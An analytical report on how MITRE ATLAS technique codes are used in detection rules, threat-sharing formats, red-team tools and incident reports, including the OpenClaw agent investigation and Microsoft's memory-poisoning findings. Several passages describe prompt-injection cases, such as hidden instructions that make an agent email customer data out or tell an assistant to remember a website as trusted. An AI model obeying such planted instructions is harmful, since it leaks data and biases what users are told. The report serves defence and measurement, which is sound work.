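A shaded cell can hide gaps in coverage, as one of Elastic's rules for prompt injection shows. According to detection.fyi, the rule examines messages that users send to models through Amazon's Bedrock service or ChatGPT Enterprise. A classifier looks for signs of an attack, such as attempts to override the model's instructions or disguise words. A language model then reviews the suspicious messages and discards likely false alarms. Elastic labels the rule AML.T0051.000, direct injection, which is correct because the rule reads what users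 type. It would miss an instruction hidden in a web page, but this rule alone would be enough to shade the cell for prompt injection. Elastic prints in each cell the number of sub-techniques that have rules, so a careful reader could spot the gap.

The same rule also has the code for LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054. Elastic often gives a rule several codes, presumably because one log entry can fit more than one technique. Another rule, for software packages that steal developers' passwords and keys, lists three techniques and a sub-technique. Anyone who totals alerts by technique will therefore count some alerts two or three times. A customer also can't tell from the codes alone which techniques the attacker used.

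### Keeping up with monthly releases

Elastic ties each version of its software to one release of ATT&CK, and it went through six ATT&CK releases between versions 9.0 and 9.6. ATLAS will be harder to follow because it has a new release every month. The Mac rule cites the August release of ATLAS, while the grid uses September's. The grid also has a tactic called AI Attack Adaptation that wasn't in the July file. It may be a new name for AI Attack Staging, which would mean that even the column headings have changed within two months.

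Elastic's software warns customers when a rule uses a tactic or technique that the supported release no longer includes, and it lists the rules that need new codes. Someone still has to choose those codes, which a large vendor can assign to an employee, but a hospital with five rules of its own may not act on the warning for a year.

Software that reads MITRE's ATLAS data file directly can also break when the file's layout changes. A mirror of *Detection Rules*, the repository where Elastic develops its rules, includes a full copy of the November 2025 file, probably so that a program can check the codes in new rules. In that version, each technique's record contains its tactics. The July 2026 version stores the links between techniques and tactics separately and renames several fields, for example from "created_date" to "created-date". A program written for the old layout would fail on the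 new one until someone rewrote part of it.

Including ATLAS codes in a product is easier than assigning them to the right techniques. The small free library *atlas-detect 0.1.0*, listed on Docs.rs, is advertised as detecting more than 90 AI attack techniques by matching patterns in text, but it gives the name Active Scanning to AML.T0000, the code for a different technique.

### How many rules have an ATLAS code?

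A complete count would require Elastic's whole repository, but samples give a rough idea of the scale. A detection.fyi list from autumn 2026 shows the tags of 27 recently updated Elastic rules, eight of which have ATLAS codes. All eight involve AI services or tools. The other 19 mostly detect ordinary attacks, such as tampering with file permissions on Linux. Two of the 19 use machine learning to find malicious activity on Windows. Elastic was right to leave ATLAS codes off those two, because they use AI as the detection method and the attacks they detect don't target AI.

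Eight in 27 is far higher than the share in the full collection would be, because Elastic had just updated a batch of AI rules. An older list on detection.fyi has only 24 Elastic rules in the category for language models, while Virkud's team counted 473 Elastic rules with ATT&CK tags in 2022. Even if all 24 had ATLAS codes, there would be about one for every twenty rules with an ATT&CK tag, and the number of rules with ATT&CK tags has probably grown since 2022.

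Most of what happens on a company's computers has nothing to do with AI, and rules for detecting attacks on AI need logs that many companies don't collect yet, so this small number doesn't mean that Elastic is reluctant to use ATLAS. The share of a vendor's AI rules that have ATLAS codes would be a better measure of its use.

Together, the eight rules, the Mac rule and two rules for prompts and model responses name 12 different techniques, about 12% of the 101 in the July release. This is a minimum because the sample is small.

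Several of the rules are about LLMjacking, which means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Elastic detects it differently on each cloud service:

| Cloud service | What sets off the rule | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One account uses models from three or more countries and three or more internet addresses | AML.T0012, AML.T0091 |
| Amazon | One account uses models from two places too far apart to travel between in the time | AML.T0012, AML.T0091 |
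| Google | An account uses models from a network it hasn't used in the past 14 days | AML.T0012 |
| Microsoft | A powerful account reads or replaces the service's keys for the first time in seven days | AML.T0055 |

AML.T0012 is Valid Accounts, the use of someone's real login, and AML.T0055 is Unsecured Credentials. The Microsoft rule has a different code because it covers an earlier step, when the attacker gets the keys. A search for AML.T0012 would therefore miss it, and would also return a rule about granting people access to Google's models, which may be harmless.

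Elastic's own LLMjacking tag finds all four rules, so it works better than ATLAS for an analyst who wants everything about this one crime. The ATLAS code is useful for comparing Elastic's alerts with another product's, since the other vendor may have a different word for LLMjacking or none at all. So far this benefit is mostly potential, because the other product must also have ATLAS codes and both vendors must choose the same ones.

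### MISP and STIX can carry the codes between organisations

Detection rules are mostly used inside one company. MISP and STIX, two formats in which organisations exchange information about attacks, both have a place for ATLAS codes, so the codes can also be shared between organisations.

MISP is free software for sharing records of attacks. A bank, for example, can describe an incident, attach a technique from a built-in catalogue and send the record to other members of its sharing group. The catalogue for ATLAS is called *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*. Each entry has the technique's name, code, description and tactic, a link to MITRE's website and a UUID, a long identifier meant for software.

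MISP normally builds a record's label from the entry's name, and this catalogue puts the ATLAS code in a secondary field. This causes a problem because MITRE changes names much more readily than codes. In the November 2024 copy of the catalogue, AML.T0000 is "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials", but a year later MITRE was calling it "Search Open Technical Databases". Two organisations with different copies could attach different labels to the same technique, and a simple search for one label would miss the other. Matching on the code or the UUID would avoid this.

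An old copy also lacks newer techniques. The 2024 catalogue doesn't include AML.T0086, so anyone still using it couldn't record that an attacker had stolen data through an agent's tools. The copy has errors in its links too. Domains (AML.T0008.002) should belong to Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008), but its link points to the wrong UUID. A program that uses these links to group sub-techniques under their parents would leave Domains out.

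ATLAS is also available in STIX, the standard exchange format, and the software company dogesec has analysed that version in detail. Each ATLAS technique is an "attack-pattern" object, as ATT&CK techniques are, so a tool that handles one catalogue should need few changes to handle the other. The technique's code is in a field for external references, under the source name "mitre-atlas". Other objects hold the tactics and mitigations, and links record which mitigation applies to which technique.

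The entry for AML.T0000 has the same UUID in STIX and MISP, so a company that receives one report in each format can tell that both refer to the same technique, even if the names differ.

The October 2024 STIX version had 14 tactics, 52 techniques and 39 sub-techniques. The object types dogesec found in it don't include case studies, so users would have had to go to MITRE's website to see how attackers had combined the techniques.

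Support in these formats makes it possible to exchange ATLAS labels but doesn't show that anyone does. A MISP server can store the whole ATLAS catalogue without anyone attaching an entry to an incident. A count of shared records with ATLAS labels would be much better evidence, but most sharing groups are private. dogesec reports that its own intelligence team increasingly classifies research with ATLAS, which is at least some sign of demand.

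### Companies that help write ATLAS

Some vendors also contribute to ATLAS. Trend Micro contributed case study AML.CS0028, in which an attacker compromises a software supplier to poison a model that a company is still developing. Trend Micro calls it the first ATLAS case study of an attack path through cloud systems and containers (packages for running software). The case study links each stage of the attack to an ATLAS technique.

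Writing a case study like this is much stronger evidence of commitment than publishing an explainer page, because it takes staff time and the author has to read the definitions closely enough to choose between similar techniques. But the information goes from the vendor to MITRE. A contribution shows that a few of the vendor's researchers can work in ATLAS terms, but it doesn't show whether the vendor's products or customers use them.

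Contributors also get publicity. Trend Micro points out that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020 and presents its own as "both rare and highly impactful". The small number helps Trend Micro, but ATLAS needs many outsiders to report attacks for its evidence to keep up with its list of techniques.

Zenity has a more direct interest, because it sells software that protects AI agents and worked with MITRE on 14 techniques for attacks on them, announced in October 2025. Customers who check their coverage against ATLAS will notice any technique they have no protection against, and Zenity can offer them that protection. This doesn't make the techniques wrong, since MITRE decides what goes in, attacks on agents do occur, and a company that studies them every day is a sensible one to ask. But growth in the agent part of ATLAS partly reflects which companies offered to help.

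The 16 organisations in MITRE's Secure AI project have a similar mixture of motives. CrowdStrike is one of them, so its explainer is publicity from a contributor as well as a sign of interest. Some of the project's results could still be useful to outsiders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reports that the team wrote code for simulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, and plans to release it publicly.

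### Vendors with their own codes

Zenity contributed to ATLAS but also has its own rule codes, which mostly serve a different purpose from ATLAS codes. Its rule on exposed secrets in an AI's messages has six codes, all ending in 00501. The letter before the number seems to stand for the service, such as Microsoft Foundry or ChatGPT Enterprise. An engineer can use a Zenity code to find the exact rule that fired and the service it was monitoring, but can't do this with an ATLAS code because many rules in many products may share it.

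Elastic also needs its own identifiers, and every rule in its collection has a UUID, with the ATLAS codes in separate fields. A customer given only a vendor's code would have to work out the ATLAS technique without help. For example, ZN_P00236 is for an AI agent that sends an email to a forbidden domain. The customer might guess AML.T0086, which would be right if an attacker had used the agent to steal data, but no ATLAS technique would apply if an employee had mistyped an address.

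Cisco's alternative competes with ATLAS more directly because it classifies the threats themselves. In December 2025 the company published its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, arguing that ATLAS and other existing schemes each cover only some AI risks. Cisco wanted one scheme for both attacks and harmful content, which is reasonable if a security team is responsible for both. ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user doesn't really belong in it.

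Using different schemes makes alerts harder to compare for customers who have products from several vendors. To compare an alert under Cisco's scheme with one from Elastic, they need a table that matches the two sets of codes, and the comparison can only be as precise as the broader of the two categories. If one scheme had a single category for all prompt injection, converting AML.T0051.001 into it would lose the detail that the instruction came from a document or web page.

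## Do red teams plan, test and report in ATLAS terms?

Before a test, a red team can go through the ATLAS catalogue to decide which attacks to try. Afterwards, it can label each weakness it found with an ATLAS identifier, so that the system's owner can look up the definition and compare the finding with last year's.

Planning needs less precision than reporting. A bank preparing a red-team test of its customer chatbot could work from the 16 tactics alone, and might notice from them that nobody had considered data theft. In the final report, the tactic "Exfiltration" would be too vague. If the report cited the technique AML.T0086, the bank's engineers would know that the data left through one of the AI agent's own tools and would start the repair there.

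*MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner*, a small personal project, argues that ATLAS gives testers a baseline for coverage and that shared names keep their reports consistent. Mindgard, which sells automated red teaming, makes the second argument for a feature that aligns its attack library with ATLAS. The labels in testers' tools make it easier to judge whether testers accept these arguments.

### Microsoft and MITRE built the first tools around ATLAS

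Microsoft helped create ATLAS and was the first company known to build a red-team tool on it. In 2021, Eidson quoted Microsoft's Ram Shankar Siva Kumar as saying that the company was "automating parts of MITRE's ATLAS framework" with a tool it had recently made open source. He didn't name the tool, but it was almost certainly Counterfit, a program for attacking machine-learning models. Building on a catalogue modelled on ATT&CK suited Microsoft's general approach. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) adapts existing security assessments to AI because the company thought security staff were already overwhelmed.

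In early 2023, the ATLAS team released two plugins for red teaming, Arsenal and Almanac, according to a MITRE fact sheet. Microsoft also worked on Arsenal. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE plans more plugins, which would let its attack-simulation software, Caldera, imitate attacks on AI systems.

All these tools come from organisations that wrote ATLAS, so later tools from other developers are better evidence of whether the idea spread.

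### garak labels its tests, but mostly with other schemes

garak is a free scanner for language models. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a standard program that finds the machines on a network by sending them messages and analysing the replies. garak sends a model hostile prompts, sometimes thousands in one run, and other parts of the program check the answers for signs of failure. Some of these checks look for a fixed phrase, and others use a trained classifier.

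Each garak test, called a probe, has a list of tags. A user can run only the tests with a certain tag and then group the report by a labelling scheme. The October 2026 help text gives two examples of such schemes: the list of top risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and the taxonomy of AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities. garak therefore already supports labels at both points where a red team could use ATLAS, which are choosing tests and reporting results.

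One of garak's tests for prompt injection tries to make a model repeat a violent phrase. garak gives it ten tags:

| Scheme or family | Number of tags | What the tags record |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | 1 | A security effect, S0403 |
| OWASP | 1 | Prompt injection, LLM01 |
| EU AI Act | 2 | Violent content; robustness against attackers |
| Quality | 2 | Violent content; stability of the model's instructions |
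| Payload | 1 | Unwanted violence |
| Attack style | 3 | Ways of wording the prompt, such as capital letters |

None of the ten tags is an ATLAS code, although ATLAS has one for this attack, probably AML.T0051.000 (direct prompt injection). The template for new tests in garak's *Writing a Probe* also has AVID and OWASP tags but no ATLAS tag. ATLAS tags may appear elsewhere in the collection, but these two examples show which schemes garak's developers think of first. Three of the five lead developers worked at NVIDIA, which helped write the first version of ATLAS, so familiarity with ATLAS evidently didn't lead them to use it here.

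The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical. AVID's *garak* explains that the tags can hold any classification in MISP's format, and MISP has had an ATLAS catalogue for years. Many of the codes would also be easy to choose. garak's developers want each test named after the attack method instead of the harm it causes, and they record the tester's aim in a separate field, much as ATLAS separates techniques from tactics. Somebody would still have to assign a code to every test and check the codes against each monthly release, and garak's users may never have asked for that.

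Derczynski and colleagues warn that grouping the same test results under different schemes produces different headline scores and makes failures look concentrated in different places. Suppose a chatbot resists nearly every direct injection but obeys most instructions hidden in documents. Grouping by LLM01 would merge the two results into one mediocre score, whereas grouping by ATLAS sub-technique would show that the documents are the problem.

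Some users will see neither grouping. The tag filter and the reporting scheme are both empty in the sample settings of NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, which is for the company's packaged version of garak. A team that copies these settings runs its tests without choosing any catalogue.

### promptfoo and DeepTeam use tactics instead of techniques

promptfoo, another open tool for testing AI applications, does include ATLAS. A user who selects "mitre:atlas:exfiltration" gets a set of tests for leaks of personal data, system prompts and so on. According to promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* page, the tool has tests for 15 of the 16 tactics. It marks the remaining one, AI Model Access, as a gap, which is more candid than most coverage charts.

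ATLAS labels can also appear in the report. Promptfoo lets users choose which frameworks the report shows, and by default it shows all of them, including ATLAS, several OWASP lists and the EU AI Act. This makes promptfoo better evidence of ATLAS use than garak, though users who keep the default haven't specifically asked for ATLAS labels.

promptfoo's labels are also coarse. Users can choose a numbered risk such as "owasp:llm:01" from OWASP's list, but the ATLAS example in the table of frameworks from Promptfoo is a whole tactic, reconnaissance. promptfoo names six technique codes, including AML.T0051 and AML.T0086, and claims that its tests match them. It presents them only as examples of real attacks, though, without showing which test goes with which code. A tester who finds that a hidden instruction can steal customer data would learn more from promptfoo's own name for the test, "indirect-prompt-injection",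 than from its ATLAS label, Exfiltration.

Grouping by tactic also makes one test count several times. promptfoo's example settings for six tactics contain 30 entries, but only 24 different ones. Indirect prompt injection appears under Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration. This is correct in principle, since an injected prompt can serve more than one goal, but a chatbot with one weakness can seem to fail at three stages of an attack.

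DeepTeam, an open tool from Confident AI, also stops at tactics and covers fewer of them. A January 2026 copy of its *MITRE ATLAS* page lists six, each with its proper code, such as AML.TA0010 for Exfiltration. The page lists five of the missing tactics, including Persistence and Discovery, as example weaknesses under Resource Development instead of as separate tactics.

ATLAS is one of six frameworks in DeepTeam's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, next to two OWASP lists, a risk framework from NIST (the US standards agency) and two others. Confident AI's paid platform offers four of these as templates. In Confident AI's *Red Teaming Frameworks & Policies*, the company explains that the platform pairs every weakness in a category with every attack method, so that

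**test cases in a category = weaknesses × attack methods**

DeepTeam lists five example weaknesses and four example attack methods for Initial Access, which would make 20 test cases. Customers can add or delete any of them, so two companies could start from the ATLAS template and run different tests. The phrase "tested against MITRE ATLAS" therefore means little in a report that doesn't list the tests.

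Confident AI doesn't promote ATLAS much either. Its *Red Team Using DeepEval* recommends starting with a framework and suggests OWASP's list or NIST's. The results go into a risk profile on the platform, but it is less clear than with promptfoo whether a finding keeps its ATLAS label there.

A much smaller tool, ai-blackteam, uses actual ATLAS technique codes. Its *MITRE ATLAS* page explains that the program stores the codes with each attack, shows them beside OWASP's categories and suggests citing them in red-team reports. The larger tools don't use ATLAS this fully, but it is unclear who develops ai-blackteam or how many people run it.

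| Tool | Schemes on its tests | ATLAS detail | Does the label reach the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | AVID, OWASP and others | None in the documented examples | Yes, if the user groups by scheme |
| promptfoo | ATLAS, OWASP, NIST and others | 15 tactics | Yes, by default |
| DeepTeam | ATLAS, OWASP, NIST and others | 6 tactics | Uncertain |
| ai-blackteam | ATLAS and OWASP | Techniques | The tool shows the codes, and testers can copy them |

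The table leaves out PyRIT, Microsoft's later tool for testing generative AI, and its absence is not evidence that PyRIT lacks ATLAS labels.

By the levels of use set out earlier, promptfoo and DeepTeam have ATLAS mappings, and only ai-blackteam stores technique codes as data. OWASP appears in all four tools and in the scanner from Giskard, whose *Prompt Injection* files the attack under OWASP's LLM01. OWASP also competes with ATLAS at the planning stage. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to define their objectives, study the system and then identify threats, and refers them to the Exchange's own list of threats.

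### What the published findings use

AVID publishes test results, including a report on how Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 handled one of garak's tests for latent injection, meaning instructions buried in a longer text (AVID, 2026). The model passed 215 of 256 attempts, or 84%. AVID identifies the test by its garak name, latentinjection.LatentInjectionFactSnippetEiffel.

Like one of Zenity's rule codes, that name identifies the exact test but means nothing in another tool. Tagging the result with AML.T0051.001 would link it to one from promptfoo, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable, because the same model will score lower on the tool with more effective prompts.

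The main number in most red-team reports is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a bad answer (16% here). Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), of the software company Infosys, warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that this rate may change when someone repeats the test, and that prompts unrelated to an application's purpose can make it misleading. They say testers should attack a banking chatbot, for example, with questions about banking. An ATLAS code doesn't help with either problem, which may be one reason testers can do without it.

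Microsoft's account of red-teaming 100 generative AI products is probably the best-known report by a company's own red team. Srivastava and colleagues summarise three of its eight lessons: automation increases coverage, people remain indispensable, and red teaming differs from benchmarking. These lessons concern how to organise the work, so they don't show which labels Microsoft gave its findings.

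It is also unclear how widely ATLAS identifiers are used in the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (the reports these companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks) or in the evaluations of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a tool that prints ATLAS tactics, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's safety researchers use ATLAS terms in their reports.

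Searching these documents for "AML.T" would be quick, but finding no matches would be hard to interpret, because much of what laboratories test isn't an attack on an AI system.

### Security testing and misuse testing

In a security test, the red team tries to turn the system against its owner or other users, while in a misuse test it tries to get the system's help in harming someone else. Many red teams also look for harmful output, including bad answers to honest questions.

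A hospital's chatbot could fail all three. One tester hides an instruction in a referral letter and obtains another patient's records, which is a security failure. Another persuades the chatbot to explain how to make a poison, which is misuse. A third asks an ordinary question about a medicine and gets a dangerous dose, which involves no attacker.

ATLAS deals mainly with cases like the referral letter. It has some entries for misuse, such as Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), and its code for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, would cover how the second tester got past the chatbot's refusals. But the same code would apply if the chatbot had explained how to pick a lock. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model cares a great deal about which harmful information the model gives, so it needs a list of harms.

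Researchers have written many such lists. Srivastava and colleagues describe five sets of test questions for red teams and safety evaluations, and four of them sort the questions by kind of harm or safety concern:

| Test set | How it sorts the questions |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harms such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm |
| JailBench | 5 domains and 40 subcategories, in line with an official Chinese standard |
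| S-Eval | 8 dimensions and 102 narrower risks |
| SafetyBench | 7 categories, such as ethics and personal harm |
| CySecBench | 10 kinds of cyberattack, such as writing malware |

In CySecBench's 12,662 prompts the model is the attacker's assistant, whereas in most of ATLAS it is the target, so the set is less close to ATLAS than it looks. A team that works with these sets already has precise labels for what it studies, and ATLAS codes would add only the method of attack.

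The tools cover the same mixture of subjects. DeepTeam names 35 weaknesses in its feature list, 12 of them under Responsible AI, Safety and Business. Most of those 12 concern what the model writes, such as bias, graphic content and misinformation. garak tests both for prompt injection and for whether a model will complete an ethnic slur.

promptfoo shows what can happen when a tool fits misuse into ATLAS anyway. It files its tests on illegal drugs and weapons of mass harm under Resource Development. In ATLAS, that tactic is about attackers preparing for an attack on an AI system, for example by acquiring accounts or computers. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a drug recipe isn't preparing to attack the chatbot. A company could read in its report that it had failed on Resource Development and go looking for a hacker, when the real problem is that the model answers questions it should refuse.

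A difference of subject therefore justifies leaving ATLAS codes out of a report on bioweapons or slurs, but not out of one on prompt injection, the best-known attack in the catalogue. garak's developers put AVID and OWASP tags on injection tests, and Giskard uses OWASP's category, so both preferred another security vocabulary. OWASP's top ten is also easier to put on a chart than ATLAS's 101 techniques.

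The same test could be applied to the system cards by comparing their sections on prompt injection with those on dangerous knowledge. If ATLAS codes appeared only in the prompt injection sections, subject matter would explain most of their absence elsewhere. If the codes appeared in neither, the laboratories would not be using ATLAS even where it fits.

### Joining ATLAS steps to ATT&CK steps

Scanners usually test one weakness at a time, but a real intruder may need several, some of them in ordinary computers. Srivastava and colleagues recommend that red teams chain ATLAS techniques and use ATT&CK for the steps around them. In their example, the attacker poisons the documents that an AI agent searches, jailbreaks the agent to make it do more than it should, and reaches a database through one of its tools. The testers would use ATT&CK techniques for stealing passwords, maintaining access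 and extracting data.

A version of this exercise with identifiers might look like this:

| Step | Catalogue | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The tester logs in with an employee's stolen password | ATT&CK | T1078, Valid Accounts |
| The tester adds a document with a hidden instruction, and the company's AI agent obeys it | ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| The agent uses its database tool to look up customers | ATLAS | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation |
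| The agent emails the customer list to an outside address | ATLAS | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Testers who start at the chat window can easily forget the login in the first row, but that step may be the company's best chance to stop the attack. Its security staff probably already have detection rules for suspicious logins, and those rules are more likely to have ATT&CK codes than ATLAS codes. If the report uses both catalogues, the security team can check its login rules while the engineers who run the agent work on the other three steps.

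The two catalogues overlap more than the recommendation suggests. ATLAS has its own Valid Accounts technique, AML.T0012, so another tester could put the whole exercise in ATLAS. Srivastava and colleagues assign the removal of data to ATT&CK, but ATLAS has a more specific code for cases where an agent's tool removes it. Testers would have to agree on a rule beforehand. A sensible one is to use ATT&CK for any step that would work the same way in a company without AI, and ATLAS for the rest.

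Srivastava and colleagues would use ATLAS alongside the other schemes, with ATLAS for writing scenarios, OWASP's list for turning risks into families of automatic tests, and NIST's framework for organising the work and keeping evidence of it. This division suits the tools fairly well, since a scanner can run tests for OWASP's categories overnight, but people have to plan an attack that uses a stolen password and then a poisoned document.

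They also cite a comparison by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It found that most red teaming of generative AI concentrates on jailbreaks and other hostile prompts and does little threat modelling. Red teams for ordinary computer systems more often imitate a particular attacker through several stages. If this is right, many AI red teams skip the planning stage, where ATLAS would be most useful. The institute helped write the first version of ATLAS, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether testers need more structure, but the scanners do run narrow tests like those it describes.

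The review is good evidence that red teams are advised to use ATLAS, but only weak evidence that they do. Srivastava and colleagues call the chaining of ATLAS and ATT&CK "a strong pattern" without citing an exercise that used it, and they give none of the technique codes. They also report that standard frameworks have seen "wide adoption", based on a count of words in the titles, keywords and abstracts of papers. The relevant category has 1,264 hits, but it combines evaluation, taxonomies and frameworks of every kind, so a paper can be counted without mentioning ATLAS.

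## Which identifiers are used when a real incident is reported?

Reports on AI incidents in 2026 use ATLAS, ATT&CK or both, depending mostly on the role AI played. MITRE and Microsoft used ATLAS for attacks on AI agents and assistants. Anthropic used ATT&CK for a large study of attackers who had help from its Claude models.

Shared codes should be most useful in the first days after an attack, when several organisations are investigating at once and have no time to agree on terms. A company that runs the same AI agent as the victim needs to know quickly whether the attacker got in through a web page, an add-on or a stolen password, because each needs a different fix.

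### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its owner's computer and accounts without constant supervision. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four ways to attack it, the earliest of which dated from 15 days before.

| Date | Case study | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | AML.CS0048 | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet, and an outsider could read stored passwords and take over the agent |
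| 26 January | AML.CS0049 | A malicious add-on, or "skill", from a public registry could run code on a user's computer |
| 1 February | AML.CS0050 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer |
| 3 February | AML.CS0051 | Hidden instructions on a web page could put the agent under an attacker's lasting remote control |

MITRE calls these incidents, but security researchers found or demonstrated all four. HiddenLayer was behind the last one.

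The mapping table has 14 entries under nine tactics, most of which list the weakness in OpenClaw, the maturity grade and suitable defences. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't mark them in the table. Some entries can't be among the seven. Prompt injection, for example, has been in ATLAS since 2023. "Unique" is also hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. Names such as AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting could apply to almost any agent, so MITRE probably means that the work on OpenClaw prompted it to describe them. No technique in the July data file has a creation date in February, so the seven are presumably in the batch from the end of January.

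The mapping was meant to help defenders decide what to fix first. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team combined the attacks in a diagram and looked for "chokepoint techniques", the steps that attackers rely on. Blocking a step that several attacks need stops all of them. The common steps were direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration.

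A defender can then look up the defences MITRE lists for these entries. For six of the 14, it lists guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. For five, it lists limits on tool use when the agent is handling untrusted data. A company with one engineer to spare could start with those two measures because they would also help against similar attacks in future, whereas a patch for the one-click flaw would fix only that flaw.

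For three entries, though, the defence column reads "Still Under Investigation". One of them is Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE counts among the most common techniques.

The ranking is also based on too little evidence to justify "likeliest" in Sundar's title. Four demonstrations show which methods researchers chose to try, and criminals may prefer others. MITRE treats the maturity grade as a rough guide to how likely an attack is in practice, but a technique needs only one real incident to get the top grade.

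MITRE identifies the techniques by name in the report's text and table, and gives codes only for the case studies. A security team that wants to search its detection rules has to look up each technique's code first. A search for "AML.T" in the text would miss the report, even though it is plainly a mapping.

MITRE's use of its own catalogue shows that it can work fast enough to keep up with an incident, which outsiders would need before they could rely on ATLAS in an emergency. It is not evidence that others have adopted ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter mention a first "Rapid Response Report", presumably this one, as the model for later investigations. MITRE also invites organisations to report incidents to its own sharing database.

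### Four organisations, three vocabularies

OpenClaw's developers were using ATLAS before MITRE published its findings. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) is a draft threat model, last updated on 4 February, that builds on ATLAS and on diagrams of how data moves through the software. According to OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, the model covers the agent, its links to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, and the marketplace for skills. The project invites people to report new threats and propose attack chains.

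OpenClaw's use of ATLAS in its threat model is better evidence of spread than MITRE's report, because OpenClaw is not among the 16 organisations that MITRE thanked for their work on ATLAS. Its volunteer community chose ATLAS to organise the threats to its software, which was under attack. But a threat model is a plan, so it doesn't show which labels the project uses when somebody reports an actual attack.

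Trellix, a security company, instead mapped attacks on the same software, OpenClaw, to ATT&CK. In one attack, criminals trick a person into running a command or installing a fake companion tool, which puts password-stealing malware on the computer. ATT&CK suits this attack because the trick works just as well on someone who has never used AI. Trellix also covers emails and documents that hijack the agent through indirect prompt injection, for which ATLAS has an exact code, AML.T0051.001.

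Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) repeats MITRE's results, including the four cases and seven new techniques. But when Adversa AI released a free security tool for OpenClaw that month, it advertised the tool as covering all ten categories in OWASP's list of risks for AI agents. As with the red-team tools, the company knew about ATLAS but chose OWASP's shorter list for its product.

A customer who read all of this would have come across ATLAS, ATT&CK and OWASP within a few weeks. Using different frameworks may be reasonable, since malware and hijacked agents are different problems.

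Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) separates the two catalogues more clearly, reserving ATLAS for what it calls "AI-native techniques". The security company, which isn't on MITRE's list of contributors either, reviewed public incidents and research cases involving language models in July and mapped them with both catalogues. It found the most public reports in two areas: the abuse of agents and their tools, and attacks through suppliers. Security teams dealt with supplier attacks long before language models, so a report on both areas has good reason to use both catalogues.

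### Microsoft's report on poisoned memory

The clearest use of ATLAS codes in a report on real activity is in Microsoft (2026), published a day after MITRE's OpenClaw investigation. The report covers the "Summarize with AI" buttons on many websites, which open the visitor's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft found that some of these prompts also tell the assistant to remember the website as a trusted source, which could bias its recommendations weeks later.

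Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked. Success depended on the assistant and changed over time.

Near the end of the report, Microsoft splits the attack into three steps:

| Step | Tactic | Code |
|---|---|---|
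| The user clicks the button or link | Execution | T1204.001, User Execution: Malicious Link |
| The ready-made prompt gives the assistant instructions | Execution | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection |
| The prompt tells the assistant to remember the company in later conversations | Persistence | AML.T0080.000, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |

The table separates two problems with different remedies. A filter might catch the malicious prompt, but once the assistant has stored the instruction, someone has to find the entry in its memory and delete it.

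The first row gives an ATT&CK code. ATLAS also has an entry for malicious links, which MITRE used for OpenClaw, so Microsoft could have used ATLAS codes throughout. The ATT&CK code is probably more useful here, because security teams are more likely to have rules that use it.

For the second row, Microsoft used the general code AML.T0051 without specifying direct or indirect injection. The attack fits neither type neatly. The attacker isn't the user, as in a direct injection, but the text arrives where the user's own words would go, rather than in a web page or document the assistant reads. The general code is a reasonable choice, though it omits how the text reached the assistant, which a defender would want to know.

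Microsoft's names are less consistent. In the main text, Microsoft calls AML.T0080 "Memory Poisoning", but that code belongs to the broader technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, which also covers poisoning a single conversation thread. The table has the right name and sub-technique.

Zenity lists AI Agent Context Poisoning among the 14 entries it announced with MITRE in October 2025. Four months later, Microsoft, a much larger company, used the label for a new kind of attack it had found in its own data. A shared catalogue is meant to allow this kind of reuse, but both companies contribute to ATLAS, so the example doesn't show the label being used outside the group of contributors.

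Microsoft's customers didn't need the code either. Microsoft gives them three ready-made searches, covering email, Teams messages and clicked links, that find AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "authoritative". A customer could run all three, find the affected employees and clean up their assistants' memories without knowing that ATLAS exists. The report therefore maps the incident to ATLAS well but doesn't show the code being used to exchange information.

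Microsoft also gave the attack a catchier name, AI Recommendation Poisoning. Two days later, the name appeared in the title of OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor uses its own classification, which separates incidents from hazards. The entry's AI-generated summary also changed Microsoft's count of 31 companies to "over 50", apparently by confusing companies with prompts. An ATLAS code can identify the kind of attack when a report passes from one organisation to another, but it doesn't prevent errors in the figures.

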